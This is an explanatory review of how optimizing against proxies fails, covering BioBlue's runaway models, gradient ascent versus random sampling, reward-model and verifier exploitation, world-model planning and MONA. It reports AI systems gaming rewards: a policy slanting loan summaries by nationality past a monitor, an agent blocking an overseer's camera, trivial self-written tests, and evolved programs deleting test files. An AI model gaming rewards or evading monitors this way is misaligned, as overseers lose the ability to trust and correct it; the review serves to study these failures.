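The tweet-writing agents had an open-ended task, whereas *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether language models can hold a level when instructed to. The study ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, ten times each on every task, with 100 steps per run. At each step the model chose how much to add to a level, which also changed at random by between −5 and +3. The model earned a point for each unit it added, but if the level was more than 10 away from the target, it lost ten points for every unit of the distance. A model could do well by adding the shortfall when the level was low and nothing when it was high.

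Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to control. With two independent levels, they often started well and then drove one level far above its target. In the most extreme run, GPT-4o mini finished 10,978 above a target of 100. On its second-to-last step, it earned 325 points for adding 325 units and lost 109,840 points because the level was too high. The model could not lower the level itself, and the random changes lowered it by only one unit per step on average, so returning to the target would have taken about 11,000 steps.

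The scores were accurate and the model's behaviour made them worse, so this is not a Goodhart failure in the usual sense. Pihlakas and Kuriakose think the behaviour resembles that of a runaway optimizer. They suggest several possible causes, including that the model tends to fall back on maximizing when uncertain, or that it tends to continue the pattern of its recent actions.

The published logs fit the second explanation better. In the extreme run, the additions mostly went up in fives, from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325, whatever the size of the error. A controller with its sensor wired backwards would have reacted more strongly as the error grew. In another run, GPT-4o mini counted down from adding 10 to adding 3 while the level was more than 200 above its target, and a maximizer would have no reason to count down. In a separate task about harvesting a renewable resource, the same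 model repeated harvests of 2, 3 and 4 from step 34 to the end.

A further task rewarded the model for each of two running totals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. At each step, the model could add up to ten units, split between the totals. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku went from an even split to 6 and 4, then 7 and 3, and eventually put all ten units into the first total for the last 90 steps. By the end, those ten units earned less than one point per step. They would have earned about six in the other total, and the imbalance penalty was 460 points per step. This looks like maximizing one total, but the model could also have been counting upwards until it reached the cap. Explicitly telling the models to balance the totals reduced such failures but didn't eliminate them.

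Pihlakas and Kuriakose picked out the failures by hand and did not report how often they occurred, so their results show that these two models can lose a set point but not how likely that is. Newer models may behave differently. Every prompt included the full history of earlier actions and rewards, although the model needed only the current levels to choose well. Repeating the runs without that history would help separate the two explanations, since a model that cannot see its earlier actions has no pattern to continue.

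## Climbing a proxy's gradient compared with random sampling

A thermostat stops adjusting when its reading reaches the target. *Gradient ascent*, which is gradient descent run uphill, also works by small corrections, but it has no target and just keeps raising the proxy:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla U(x).$$

Here x is the design itself, such as the dimensions of a rocket, and the proxy U stays fixed. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked how climbing the proxy's gradient interacts with Goodhart's law. He wanted to know whether designs found by climbing from random starting points have lower true value than randomly drawn designs with the same high proxy score.

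Garrabrant often thought of "n bits of optimization" as sampling 2ⁿ designs, and he suspected that this was a poor model of *local search*, which moves step by step from a design to a better neighbour. He also had a practical reason for asking: he wanted to keep human approval as a final test. He compared two procedures:

- In procedure A, an AI designs rockets to written specifications, and people sample its designs until they find one they approve of.
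- In procedure B, the AI also has an accurate model of a person and optimizes its designs for that model's approval. People then sample the designs as before.

Procedure B worried him more. He expected approval to remain a good indicator of value even across a very large random sample, but not across designs that local search had tuned to win approval. He added that he might be wrong, and that Procedure A might be less safe than it looked.

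Comparing designs at equal proxy scores separates local search from every kind of random selection. If μ(x) is the density of designs under random drawing, the best of n draws has density

$$n\,F(U(x))^{n-1}\,\mu(x),$$

where F(u) is the share of designs that score below u. The factor in front of μ(x) depends only on the score, so it is the same for all designs with that score. The best of a million draws therefore has the same expected true value as a single draw that happened to score as high. Climbing changes the designs themselves, so this argument doesn't apply to it.

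### The experiment

Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen studied this question with small neural networks. The "true value" was a network with ten inputs, three hidden layers of ten units and an output between 0 and 1. They trained it on 1,023 random data points because untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy could learn them very easily. The proxy was a network of the same shape, trained on the true network's values at 50 random points.

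They drew a million random points, then moved the same points by 50 steps of gradient ascent on the proxy. They sorted both sets into bands of proxy score 0.01 wide and compared the two sets' average true value within each band. They repeated this ten times and averaged the results. In most bands, the climbed points had lower true value than the random ones, as Garrabrant had expected.

They then trained a new proxy to match the true network's gradients at the sampled points, rather than its values. This reversed the result, and points reached by climbing the proxy's gradient now had higher true value than random points with the same proxy score.

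Two checks supported the method. Taking the best of 100 random points gave the same result as taking single random points, as the formula above requires. Within each band, the average proxy scores of the two sets differed by at most about 0.01.

The same climbing procedure did worse than sampling on one proxy and better on the other, so Garrabrant's question has no general answer. The second proxy was trained on more information, because a gradient in ten dimensions is ten numbers, which gave it 500 numbers to the first proxy's 50. That could explain why the second proxy was more accurate, but not by itself why climbing it beat sampling from it. Training a proxy on gradients would be hard with human approval, because people can say whether they approve of a rocket but not how their approval would change with each of its dimensions.

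### Errors in height and errors in slope

John Maxwell's reply to Garrabrant suggests an explanation. Write the proxy as U = V + W, where V is true value and W is error. The gradient of U is then the sum of the gradients of V and W, and climbing mostly follows whichever is steeper. A small step raises the proxy by η|∇U|² and true value by η∇U·∇V. If the slopes of V and W are uncorrelated, the share of the proxy's average gain that is true value is

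$$\frac{E|\nabla V|^2}{E|\nabla V|^2 + E|\nabla W|^2}.$$

For random sampling with normal distributions, the corresponding share is σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_W²). The formula for climbing is the same, but with slopes in place of heights. Climbing therefore starts out better than sampling if error makes up less of the proxy's slope than of its height, and worse if it makes up more.

Suppose V and W are random smooth surfaces with equal variance, which differ only in how quickly they vary from place to place.

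| Distance over which the error varies | True value's share, random sampling | True value's share, first step of a climb |
|---|---|---|
| Half that of true value | 50% | 20% |
| The same | 50% | 50% |
| Twice that of true value | 50% | 80% |

A network that matches heights at 50 scattered points can still slope the wrong way between them, which puts it near the top row. A network that matches slopes may be too high or too low over wide regions, but that hardly affects the direction of the climb. This probably explains the reversal, though Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen did not report the slope errors that would confirm it.

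The result of a longer climb depends on the shape of the whole peak. Maxwell imagined error that forms peaks with narrow tops and broad bases. Random sampling would rarely hit the top of such a peak, but climbing would reach it from anywhere on the base. This difference can be very large in many dimensions. In ten dimensions, a base with twice the radius of the top has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times the volume.

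Another reply drew the opposite conclusion from the same geometry. Water flowing downhill across the United States is much more likely to end up at the mouth of the Mississippi than in Death Valley, even though Death Valley is lower, because far more land drains into the Mississippi. Similarly, a working rocket probably has many almost-working rockets around it, so local search can find it from many starting points. Small changes would ruin a rocket whose shape spells out a persuasive message to the inspector. Local search might therefore be safer than sampling, even in procedure B. This argument fails if local search can also reach the exploits from many starting points, and adversarial examples, which Garrabrant gave as a reason for concern, suggest that this is true of some.

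Maxwell also pointed out that climbing and random sampling can be fairly compared in ways other than at equal scores. Climbing reaches scores that random sampling almost never does, and in the table even the worst climb gains some true value on its first step. If the error is unrelated to true value and about the same size everywhere, he expected the best climbed designs to be better than the best random ones. He thought that assumption would often fail for trained models, whose errors tend to grow with distance from their training data.

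A further reply argued that random error is the wrong thing to study, because real failures come from trade-offs. A factory rewarded for the number of nails it makes will produce huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. But a factory with random settings could make more nails without making them worse, by fixing its mistakes. It has to sacrifice quality only once it is working about as efficiently as it can.

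### Turning at the boundary

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) expresses this idea geometrically, describing each policy by its occupancy measure. A policy's expected reward is the sum of the frequencies in this measure, each multiplied by its reward, so each reward function corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of occupancy measures. The achievable measures form a solid with flat faces.

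A policy that starts inside this solid and climbs the proxy reward moves in a straight line. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the policy reaches a face, it can't continue in the same direction, so it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. That direction may lower the true reward.

Neth's example, in which the goal is happiness x plus beauty y and the proxy is happiness alone, works the same way, although its boundary is the curve 2^x + 2^y = 20. Someone who starts with two units of each and climbs the proxy gains happiness without losing beauty until x reaches 4, and true value rises from 4 to 6. After that, more happiness requires less beauty. By the end, happiness has risen by another quarter of a unit and beauty has fallen by two units.

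True value can fall after a turn only if the angle between the proxy and the goal is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the boundary. In the example, these angles are 45 and 14 degrees, so the condition is met. The risk is lower when the proxy is closer to the goal, and higher at later turns because the path of steepest ascent meets each new face at closer to a right angle.

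The example also shows that Garrabrant's question differs from the question of when to stop. At x = 4.2, the climber has 0.70 units of beauty and a true value of 4.90, down from 6. Points drawn at random from those with the same happiness average 0.35 units of beauty and a true value of 4.55. Climbing is now reducing true value, but it still does better than random sampling at the same score.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often true reward rises and then falls, using grid worlds, trees and random environments generated with many settings. They made each set of ten proxies by mixing the true reward with another random reward in different proportions. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 results. That figure depends on the mixture of environments and proxies, so it is not an estimate for real systems. "Optimisation pressure" meant how little randomness the training method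 required of the policy. The researchers computed a separate policy for each level of pressure instead of following a climb step by step, and they expected the sequence of policies to approximate steepest ascent.

They also derived a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the proxy is at most θ degrees from the true reward. The designer stops when the ratio of the proxy's gain per unit of distance to its gain per unit in an unobstructed climb falls below sin θ. In the happiness example, this ratio is 1 before the turn and 0.24 just after it. For θ = 45°, the threshold is 0.71, so the rule stops the climb at the turn, where the true value is 6.

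The rule prevented every fall in true reward in the experiments, but the average loss of true reward from stopping early ranged from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in grid worlds with a cliff. The rule stops as soon as any candidate true reward within θ degrees would start to fall, even if most candidates would still be rising.

### Designs that climb a learned score

Engineers sometimes train a network on past experiments to predict how well a design will perform, then improve designs by gradient ascent on the prediction. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, compared this method with a more cautious one on seven tasks. Each method produced 128 designs, which the researchers scored with the task's true objective. The table gives the median results for four tasks.

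| Task | Best design in the data | Plain ascent | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting material | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Short DNA sequence | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Body of a simulated robot | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| Controller of a simulated robot | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

The plain method did well on the first two tasks and badly on the robots. The superconductor result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the "true" score in that task was a trained model's prediction. On at least some tasks, true performance improved for a number of steps and then got worse, and someone without access to the true scores wouldn't have known when to stop.

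Trabucco and colleagues attribute the failures to the network wrongly giving high scores to designs unlike any in the data, many of them invalid. Their cautious method runs gradient ascent during training and lowers the network's scores for the designs that the ascent reaches. This helped greatly with the robots but gave worse median results than plain ascent on the other two tasks.

Testing the final designs on the real objective and keeping the best could avoid some of the failures. The best of the plain method's 128 robot controllers scored 1.04 on average, about as well as the best in the data. For robot bodies, the best scored only 0.29. The study shows that climbing can fail badly, but it doesn't answer Garrabrant's question because it didn't compare designs found by climbing with random designs that had the same predicted scores.

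Hoang, Fadhel and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Surrogates for Offline Black-Box Optimization via Gradient Matching*, prove a theorem that explains why slopes matter so much in this setting. Imagine two climbers who start from the same design, one following the true gradient and the other the proxy's. If the two gradients never differ by more than δ, each step adds at most ηδ to the distance between the climbers. It also multiplies the existing distance by at most 1 + ημ, where μ limits how quickly the true gradient changes. If the true function's slope is never steeper than ℓ, then after m steps the climbers' true values differ by at most

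$$\ell\, m\,\eta\,\delta\,(1+\eta\mu)^{m-1}.$$

A proxy that is wrong by the same amount everywhere has δ = 0, so the error does no harm. Hoang and colleagues therefore train the proxy so that its slopes account for the differences in score between pairs of known designs. Unlike the 2019 gradient-matching experiment, this doesn't require knowing the true gradient.

Climbing a proxy's gradient requires enough data to estimate it well. In *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks*, Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) found that, even on a test function with only four inputs, errors in the estimated gradient grew sharply as they reduced the training set from 8,000 examples. They reduced the problem by first training the proxy on many artificial functions resembling the real data.

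### Random and local search with image generators

A *diffusion model* makes a picture by gradually removing noise from a random starting image. In some versions, the same starting noise always gives the same picture, so people can search for noises that lead to high-scoring pictures. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared random search, which is best-of-n over starting noises, with a local search that repeatedly tries small changes to one noise and keeps the best. The local search estimates which direction raises the score by trial, without computing a gradient.

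They ran both methods on 200 prompts with the same computing budget and several automatic scorers. A separate language model then graded the pictures out of 100. The table shows the increases in score and grade over pictures made without search. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides the increase in grade by the increase in score.

| Scorer and search | Increase in score | Increase in grade | Grade per unit of score |
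|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic, random | 0.59 | 1.75 | 3.0 |
| Aesthetic, local | 0.54 | 1.61 | 3.0 |
| CLIPScore (match to prompt), random | 0.11 | 1.86 | 17 |
| CLIPScore, local | 0.10 | 1.19 | 12 |
| ImageReward (human preference), random | 0.61 | 2.80 | 4.6 |
| ImageReward, local | 0.53 | 1.93 | 3.6 |

Random search did better on both measures with every scorer. Per unit of score, local search did equally well with one scorer and worse with the other two, which weakly supports Garrabrant's suspicion. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, and the grades came from a model rather than from people.

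Ma and colleagues favour local search to limit what they call verifier hacking, or overfitting to the scorer's biases. In another experiment, random search with an image classifier as the scorer made the pictures less varied, and local search reduced this effect. They argue that random search exploits the scorer faster because it covers the whole space of noises. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) uses local search for the same reason. But local search also reached lower scores in the prompt experiment, so part of its apparent safety may come from optimizing less.

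Staying close to the starting noise doesn't guarantee a similar picture either. *MIRA* (2025) shows that tiny changes in the noise can change the picture markedly. It also reports that gradient search over the noise often produces oversaturated, unnatural pictures with high scores. Ma and colleagues also tried gradient search, but found no significant advantage over their trial-based version.

*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) warns that a reward's raw gradients can point towards effective exploits. Its training method instead generates two slightly different pictures and adjusts the model towards the one with the higher reward. This smooths out errors that vary over distances shorter than the gap between the pictures, like those in the top row of the slope table. But avoiding reward gradients is probably not enough to prevent exploitation.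 *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that image models trained by reinforcement learning exploited a wide range of rewards.

*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) contains the closest test of Garrabrant's two procedures. The researchers used an image classifier's gradient to steer a diffusion model towards pictures of a given kind, then selected the best of several results. In one version they selected with the same classifier, as in procedure B, and in the other with a second classifier that had played no part in the steering, as in procedure A. They used a third classifier to check whether the selected pictures were of the intended kind.

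| Pictures to choose from | Same classifier picks | Second classifier picks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.6% | 29.7% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 37.5% |
| 8 | 35.8% | 49.2% |

Picking from eight pictures instead of two raised accuracy by about 10 points when the classifier used for steering did the picking, and by nearly 20 when a second classifier did. This would be expected if steering had made the first classifier much less useful as a test. But the second classifier might also have been better at picking. To rule that out, Zhang and colleagues would have had to swap the two classifiers' roles.

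## Planning inside a model that contains errors

A planner judges courses of action before taking any of them, so it has to score predicted results instead of real ones. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, studied planners for simulated robots. In one task the robot pushes a T-shaped block into a given position, and its planner works like this:

1. The planner receives a picture of the table and a picture of the goal.
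2. It draws 300 random sequences of pushes.
3. A *world model*, a network trained to predict the effects of actions, predicts the final scene for each sequence.
4. The planner scores each predicted scene by how closely it matches the goal picture.
5. It keeps the ten best sequences and draws 300 new ones similar to them, for 30 rounds in all.
6. The robot carries out the average of the best sequences from the last round, once.

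Step 5 makes this planner more like the plant breeder than the editor. If a sequence scores well because of a prediction error, similar sequences probably share the error, and the next round will contain more of them.

The planner relies on two proxies, a prediction of what will happen and a score that stands in for what the designer wants. A planner might predict exactly where a block will end up but use a score that ignores the block's angle. Or the score might be right about every real scene while the world model predicts scenes that will never occur. Jia and colleagues found the second problem in Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. When they scored the real outcomes, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. When they applied the same score to the predicted outcomes, the figure was 54%, close to chance.

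### One overrated plan in a thousand

Suppose the true values of plans are spread evenly between 0 and 3. A planner predicts them exactly, except that it overestimates one plan in a thousand by 10 units. It will choose an overrated plan whenever it considers one, because even the worst of them has a predicted value of 10, while no other plan has a predicted value above 3.

A planner that examines ten plans has a 1% chance of finding an overrated one. Otherwise it picks the best of the ten, which is worth 2.73 on average. A planner that examines 10,000 plans will find about ten overrated ones, and its chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000.

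| Plans examined | Chance of at least one overrated plan | Predicted value of the choice | True value | True value if overrated plans are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.8 | 2.72 | 2.70 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.8 | 2.83 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.5 | 2.21 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 12.7 | 2.70 | 0.00 |

The third and fourth columns show the results when errors are equally likely to fall on good and bad plans. The larger search picks the best of about ten overrated plans, so it does about as well as the search of only ten plans. Its chosen plan has a predicted value of 12.7 and an actual value of 2.7. Searching 1,000 plans gives the worst result because there is often just one overrated plan, and the planner picks it regardless of its actual value.

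The last column assumes that every overrated plan is worth nothing, like a route through a wall that is missing from the world model. This assumption is often more realistic, because a model can't overrate a plan that already succeeds completely. Under it, the larger search picks a plan that is worth nothing.

Small errors in every prediction also bias the planner's estimate of the plan it chooses. If all plans are about equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the planner in effect picks the plan with the most favorable error. On average, the chosen plan then looks better than it is by 1.54σ with ten plans and 3.85σ with 10,000. Statisticians call this bias the optimizer's curse.

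### Replanning after each step

Many planners work out a whole plan, carry out only the first action, look at the result and plan again. *Efficient transfer learning and online adaptation with latent variable models for continuous control* (2018) uses this method, called model predictive control, because it tolerates errors in the model better. If the model leaves out a wall, a robot that replans can see the wall when it gets there and take a detour, while a robot that follows its original plan keeps driving into it.

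Replanning limits how long the robot follows a bad plan, but doesn't make it less likely to choose one. If errors are independent across steps, a planner that examines ten plans at each of 50 steps has a 39% chance of following an overrated plan at least once, usually for a single step. A planner that examines 10,000 plans per step will follow one at nearly every step. Replanning also can't help if the first action does irreversible damage, or if the new observation doesn't correct the error.

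*Not All Errors Matter* (2026) describes a case of this last kind. A simulated agent had to head for whichever goal was active, and the researchers added noise to the variable that indicated the active goal. Although the agent chose a new action at every step, it ended up in a hazard in 35 of 240 runs and ran out of time in another eight. The world model's total prediction error did not indicate which runs would fail.

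Looking less far ahead also helps. Each prediction starts from the last one, so errors in the predicted state build up. If every step adds an error of up to ε, the total over a plan of H steps can reach

$$\varepsilon(1 + 2 + \dots + H) = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2},$$

which is 55ε for ten steps and 1,275ε for fifty. An error of ε in each step's reward adds up to only Hε. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives bounds that grow in this way. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns differed little on one task, swinging up a jointed pendulum, and the researchers thought the short horizon and perhaps the replanning were responsible.

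### Failures of search and failures of scoring

*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) calls planning "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". Its example is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The researchers trained a model on records of an ordinary controller, then used it to optimize the valve settings. The planner chose abrupt changes, and the reactor behaved very differently from the model's predictions.

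But a planner can also fail because it never comes across a good plan. Jia and colleagues told these failures apart by having the planner score a sequence of actions known to work for each task. If that sequence scored better than everything the planner had tried, the search was at fault, because the planner would have chosen the sequence if it had found it. If not, the scoring was at fault, because the planner scored its own failing plan higher.

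In the block-pushing task, most failures were search failures (29 of 34 with one world model and 23 of 28 with another). In Metaworld, the working solution never scored higher than the planner's choice. In one case, the model predicted that the chosen plan would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

Search failures and scoring failures need different remedies. A search four times larger brought real outcomes closer to the goal only where search had been the problem. In Metaworld, averaging the 30 most similar human or scripted demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new tasks, while letting the model choose among demonstrations solved at most 87. Storing the block-pushing models' parameters less precisely turned their search failures into scoring failures. The task and the planner stayed the same, so the models' errors caused the change. The robots in the block-pushing task carried out whole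 plans without replanning, so they could not correct a bad choice.

Retraining the model is another remedy. In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a world model predicted that a robot arm would pick up a cube even when its grasp had missed. More search could not have fixed this error. The researchers collected failed attempts, retrained the model on them and then retrained the planner. The success rate on the harder tasks rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with that model, and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another world model.

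No amount of retraining is likely to remove every error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that, if policies may change over time, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or values them all equally. A single wrongly ordered pair makes a model exploitable, however small the difference and however unlikely the planner is to consider either policy, so the result is weaker than it may sound. The paper also derives a horizon within which planning is safe under a looser definition that tolerates small reversals.

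### Verifiers that guide reasoning

When a language model works through a mathematics problem, adding a line to the solution produces exactly that text. There is no physical world to predict, so only the score can be wrong. The score usually comes from a *process reward model*, a network that judges partial solutions.

Best-of-n applies the verifier only to complete solutions. *Beam search* writes several versions of the first step, keeps the highest-scoring ones, writes several continuations of each, and repeats this until the solutions are complete. It therefore depends on the verifier at every step and can't recover a line of reasoning it has dropped.

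Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared beam search and best-of-n using Google's PaLM 2 and the same verifier on 500 competition problems. Beam search did better with small budgets, but best-of-n caught up and often overtook it as the budget grew to 256 solutions. They then sorted the problems by how often the model solved them unaided. On the easier problems, beam search got worse as the budget increased, while best-of-n did not. On moderately hard problems, beam search was consistently better, and on the hardest problems neither method helped much.

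Snell and colleagues suggest that the verifier is mostly right about easy problems, so further search mainly amplifies its remaining mistakes. On harder problems, the model rarely finds a correct solution unaided, so guidance helps more. They found solutions that ended in repetitive, nearly empty steps, and others that were only one or two steps long. A third method, which looked several steps ahead before scoring, did worst for the amount of compute it used. They attribute this partly to exploitation of the verifier, but looking ahead also used much of the available compute, so the result is weak evidence that stronger search exploits the verifier more.

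In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with simply writing many solutions. They counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct. The table shows beam search's advantage, in percentage points, for one language model with two kinds of verifier. The outcome verifier estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, and the process verifier judges whether each step is correct.

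| Verifier and number of solutions | Easiest problems | Middle level | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome, 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Outcome, 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process, 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process, 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

Beam search lost at 32 solutions even though it generated eight candidates at each step for every one it kept. Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that used the outcome verifier and traced 77% to 89% of them to steps where the verifier discarded a workable line. Choosing candidates partly at random, with a preference for high scores, kept workable lines more often.

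These results seem to conflict with Snell's, where beam search did relatively well on harder problems. Much of the conflict is probably due to how the two papers measured success. Snell and colleagues had the verifier choose a final answer under both methods. Yu and colleagues counted repeated sampling as successful if any of the 32 answers was correct. That measure suits computer-checked proofs but overstates the benefit to someone who has to pick one answer.

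Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, found no significant gain from guided search over best-of-n on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-eight was right 72.7% of the time, the best form of beam search 71.9%, and a method that always extended the highest-scoring partial solution 46%. The verifier's scores had a correlation of about 0.5 with correctness near the end of a solution but only 0.37 ten steps earlier, so beam search discards its first partial solutions when the scores are least reliable.

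*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows mathematically how these mistakes compound. If a search has a 2% chance at each step of dropping every workable line, it still has one after 30 steps only 55% of the time. Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is workable, but also that the verifier overrates a bad one. Keeping several lines helps, because the search then fails only if overrated candidates fill every place.

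Their remedy is to avoid keeping similar lines, since a verifier that overrates one will probably overrate the others. With a budget of 64, this raised one small model's accuracy on the competition problems from 66.4% to 70.2%, compared with 65.8% for best-of-n. The accuracy of ordinary beam search did not decline between budgets of 16 and 64 in this study.

Step-by-step search can also keep improving as it considers more options. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model compared possible actions at each step of an agent's task. As the number of options rose from one to nine, the success rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on one benchmark and from 49.8% to 54.3% on another. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that beam search can have an advantage over best-of-n when it prunes by the language model's own probabilities and uses the reward model only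 at the end. Whether step-by-step search helps therefore depends on what it uses to prune.

### Horizon and multi-step exploits

Some exploits pay off only after several steps, so a planner finds them only if it looks far enough ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied this in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it, so a policy can learn to set up a later payoff even if it does no planning when it acts. Their method, MONA, credits an action a in situation s only with

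$$r(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where r is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the action looks for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base this approval on what actually happens afterwards.

| Task | Learned from long-run reward | Learned when each step is judged on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code to pass them | Correct but trivial tests, and code that does little more than pass them | Better tests, and code that does better on hidden tests |
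| Summarize a loan application, then decide | Hints about nationality in the summary, which the decision uses | Decisions that ignore nationality |
| Push one box into a hole, watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in two boxes | Push in one box |

In the loan task, a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary policy learned to describe the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the policy's decisions changed too. The policy trained with MONA received the same feedback but didn't learn to slant its descriptions by nationality.

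The camera task shows the effect of horizon most clearly. The agent gains 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, so blocking the camera increases its total reward if the second box takes fewer than 100 extra moves. If the planner's horizon ends before the second box, its calculation includes only the penalty for the extra moves. The main experiment computed policies from the exact rules of the grid, so the error was in the reward, not in the model. Longer horizons made the exploit more likely. But when the overseer's approval was noisy, agents with very short horizons often failed at the task, and an intermediate horizon worked best.

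Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports that in the original experiments on this task, a neural network used the exploit 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with a learned version. The exploit did not return, but the best policy did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. These runs had at most 3,072 steps, against about a million in the original, so the policies may have had too little training to find the exploit.

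MONA doesn't prevent exploits that fit into one step, such as code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. It also fails if approval depends on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a fixed copy of the model completed the loan task, the hints about nationality came back, because they still influenced the copy's decision.

### When the model and the score are exact

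Judging each step by whether it makes sense to an overseer also rules out good plans that nobody understands. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go determine exactly what a move does to the board and who has won, so a plan that wins is good even if it looks strange.

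If the overrated plans are removed from the earlier example, examining ten plans yields 2.73 on average and examining 10,000 yields 3.00. When every predicted value is correct, examining more plans can't make the choice worse. *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) compared planning with learned and true models of simulated machines, and found that the learned model often overestimated the reward while the true model did not. So planning alone doesn't cause the failure.

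Chess programs model the game exactly but usually have to estimate how good a position is, so a program that overrates its queen may gain nothing by searching more deeply. As *Selection vs Control* puts it, a search "can only do as well as its model can tell it". A forced checkmate involves no estimate, so if the program finds one, examining more moves can't turn the win into a loss.

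## Blind search and search guided by knowledge

How soon a search encounters its evaluator's mistakes depends on which candidates it tries. When one plan in a thousand was overrated and the planner drew plans at random, it had to examine about 700 for a 50% chance of finding an overrated one. A planner with information about where its model was wrong could have proposed such a plan immediately.

*Blind search* varies its candidates in ways that don't depend on how the evaluator works. A program that changes random characters in a piece of code is searching blindly, even if it keeps only the changes that pass a strict test. *Guided search* uses knowledge of the task, the evaluator or the world to shape its proposals. A programmer who reads the error message before editing is doing guided search, and so is a language model that has learned from millions of programs. The two differ in their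 *candidate distribution*, the probability of proposing each option.

Suppose a program has to pass some tests, and a certain exploit passes them without doing the task. Random edits produce the exploit once in about a billion (2³⁰) tries. A proposer that uses information about how the tests are checked produces it once in 32 tries. If each try independently produces the exploit with probability p, the chance of getting it at least once in N tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

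| Candidates | Random edits | Informed proposer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 3% |
| 32 | 1 in 34 million | 64% |
| 100 | 1 in 11 million | 96% |
| 1 billion | 61% | practically certain |

Both columns apply the same amount of selection, taking the best of 100 candidates. The exploit is 30 bits rare for the blind proposer and 5 bits rare for the informed one, and knowledge accounts for the 25-bit difference. The two proposers need not differ much overall. Raising the exploit's probability from one in 2³⁰ to one in 32, while keeping the other candidates in their old proportions, gives a KL divergence of only 0.74 bits.

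Knowledge usually makes honest solutions more likely too. If a candidate is an exploit with probability e and an honest solution with probability h, and the tests pass both and nothing else, then the share of exploits among the passing candidates is

$$\frac{e}{e+h}.$$

| Proposer | Exploit | Honest solution | Exploits among passing candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 1 in 2³⁰ | 1 in 2²⁰ | about 1 in 1,000 |
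| Knows only the task | 1 in 2³⁰ | 1 in 4 | about 1 in 270 million |
| Knows the task and the tests | 1 in 32 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 9 |
| Knows the tests, but the task is hard | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,000 | about 31 in 32 |

The formula also explains why blind search ends up with an exploit most of the time if one is simpler than the intended solution.

### Exploits that random changes found

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who breed programs and designs by random variation and selection. Lehman and colleagues chose the stories from 90 submissions, so we can't infer from them how often blind search finds exploits, but they do show what it can find.

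Several stories concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them. In one trial, it had to fix a sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another trial, the score depended on how closely the output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the way the test was written then gave that candidate and all its competitors perfect scores. When researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever.

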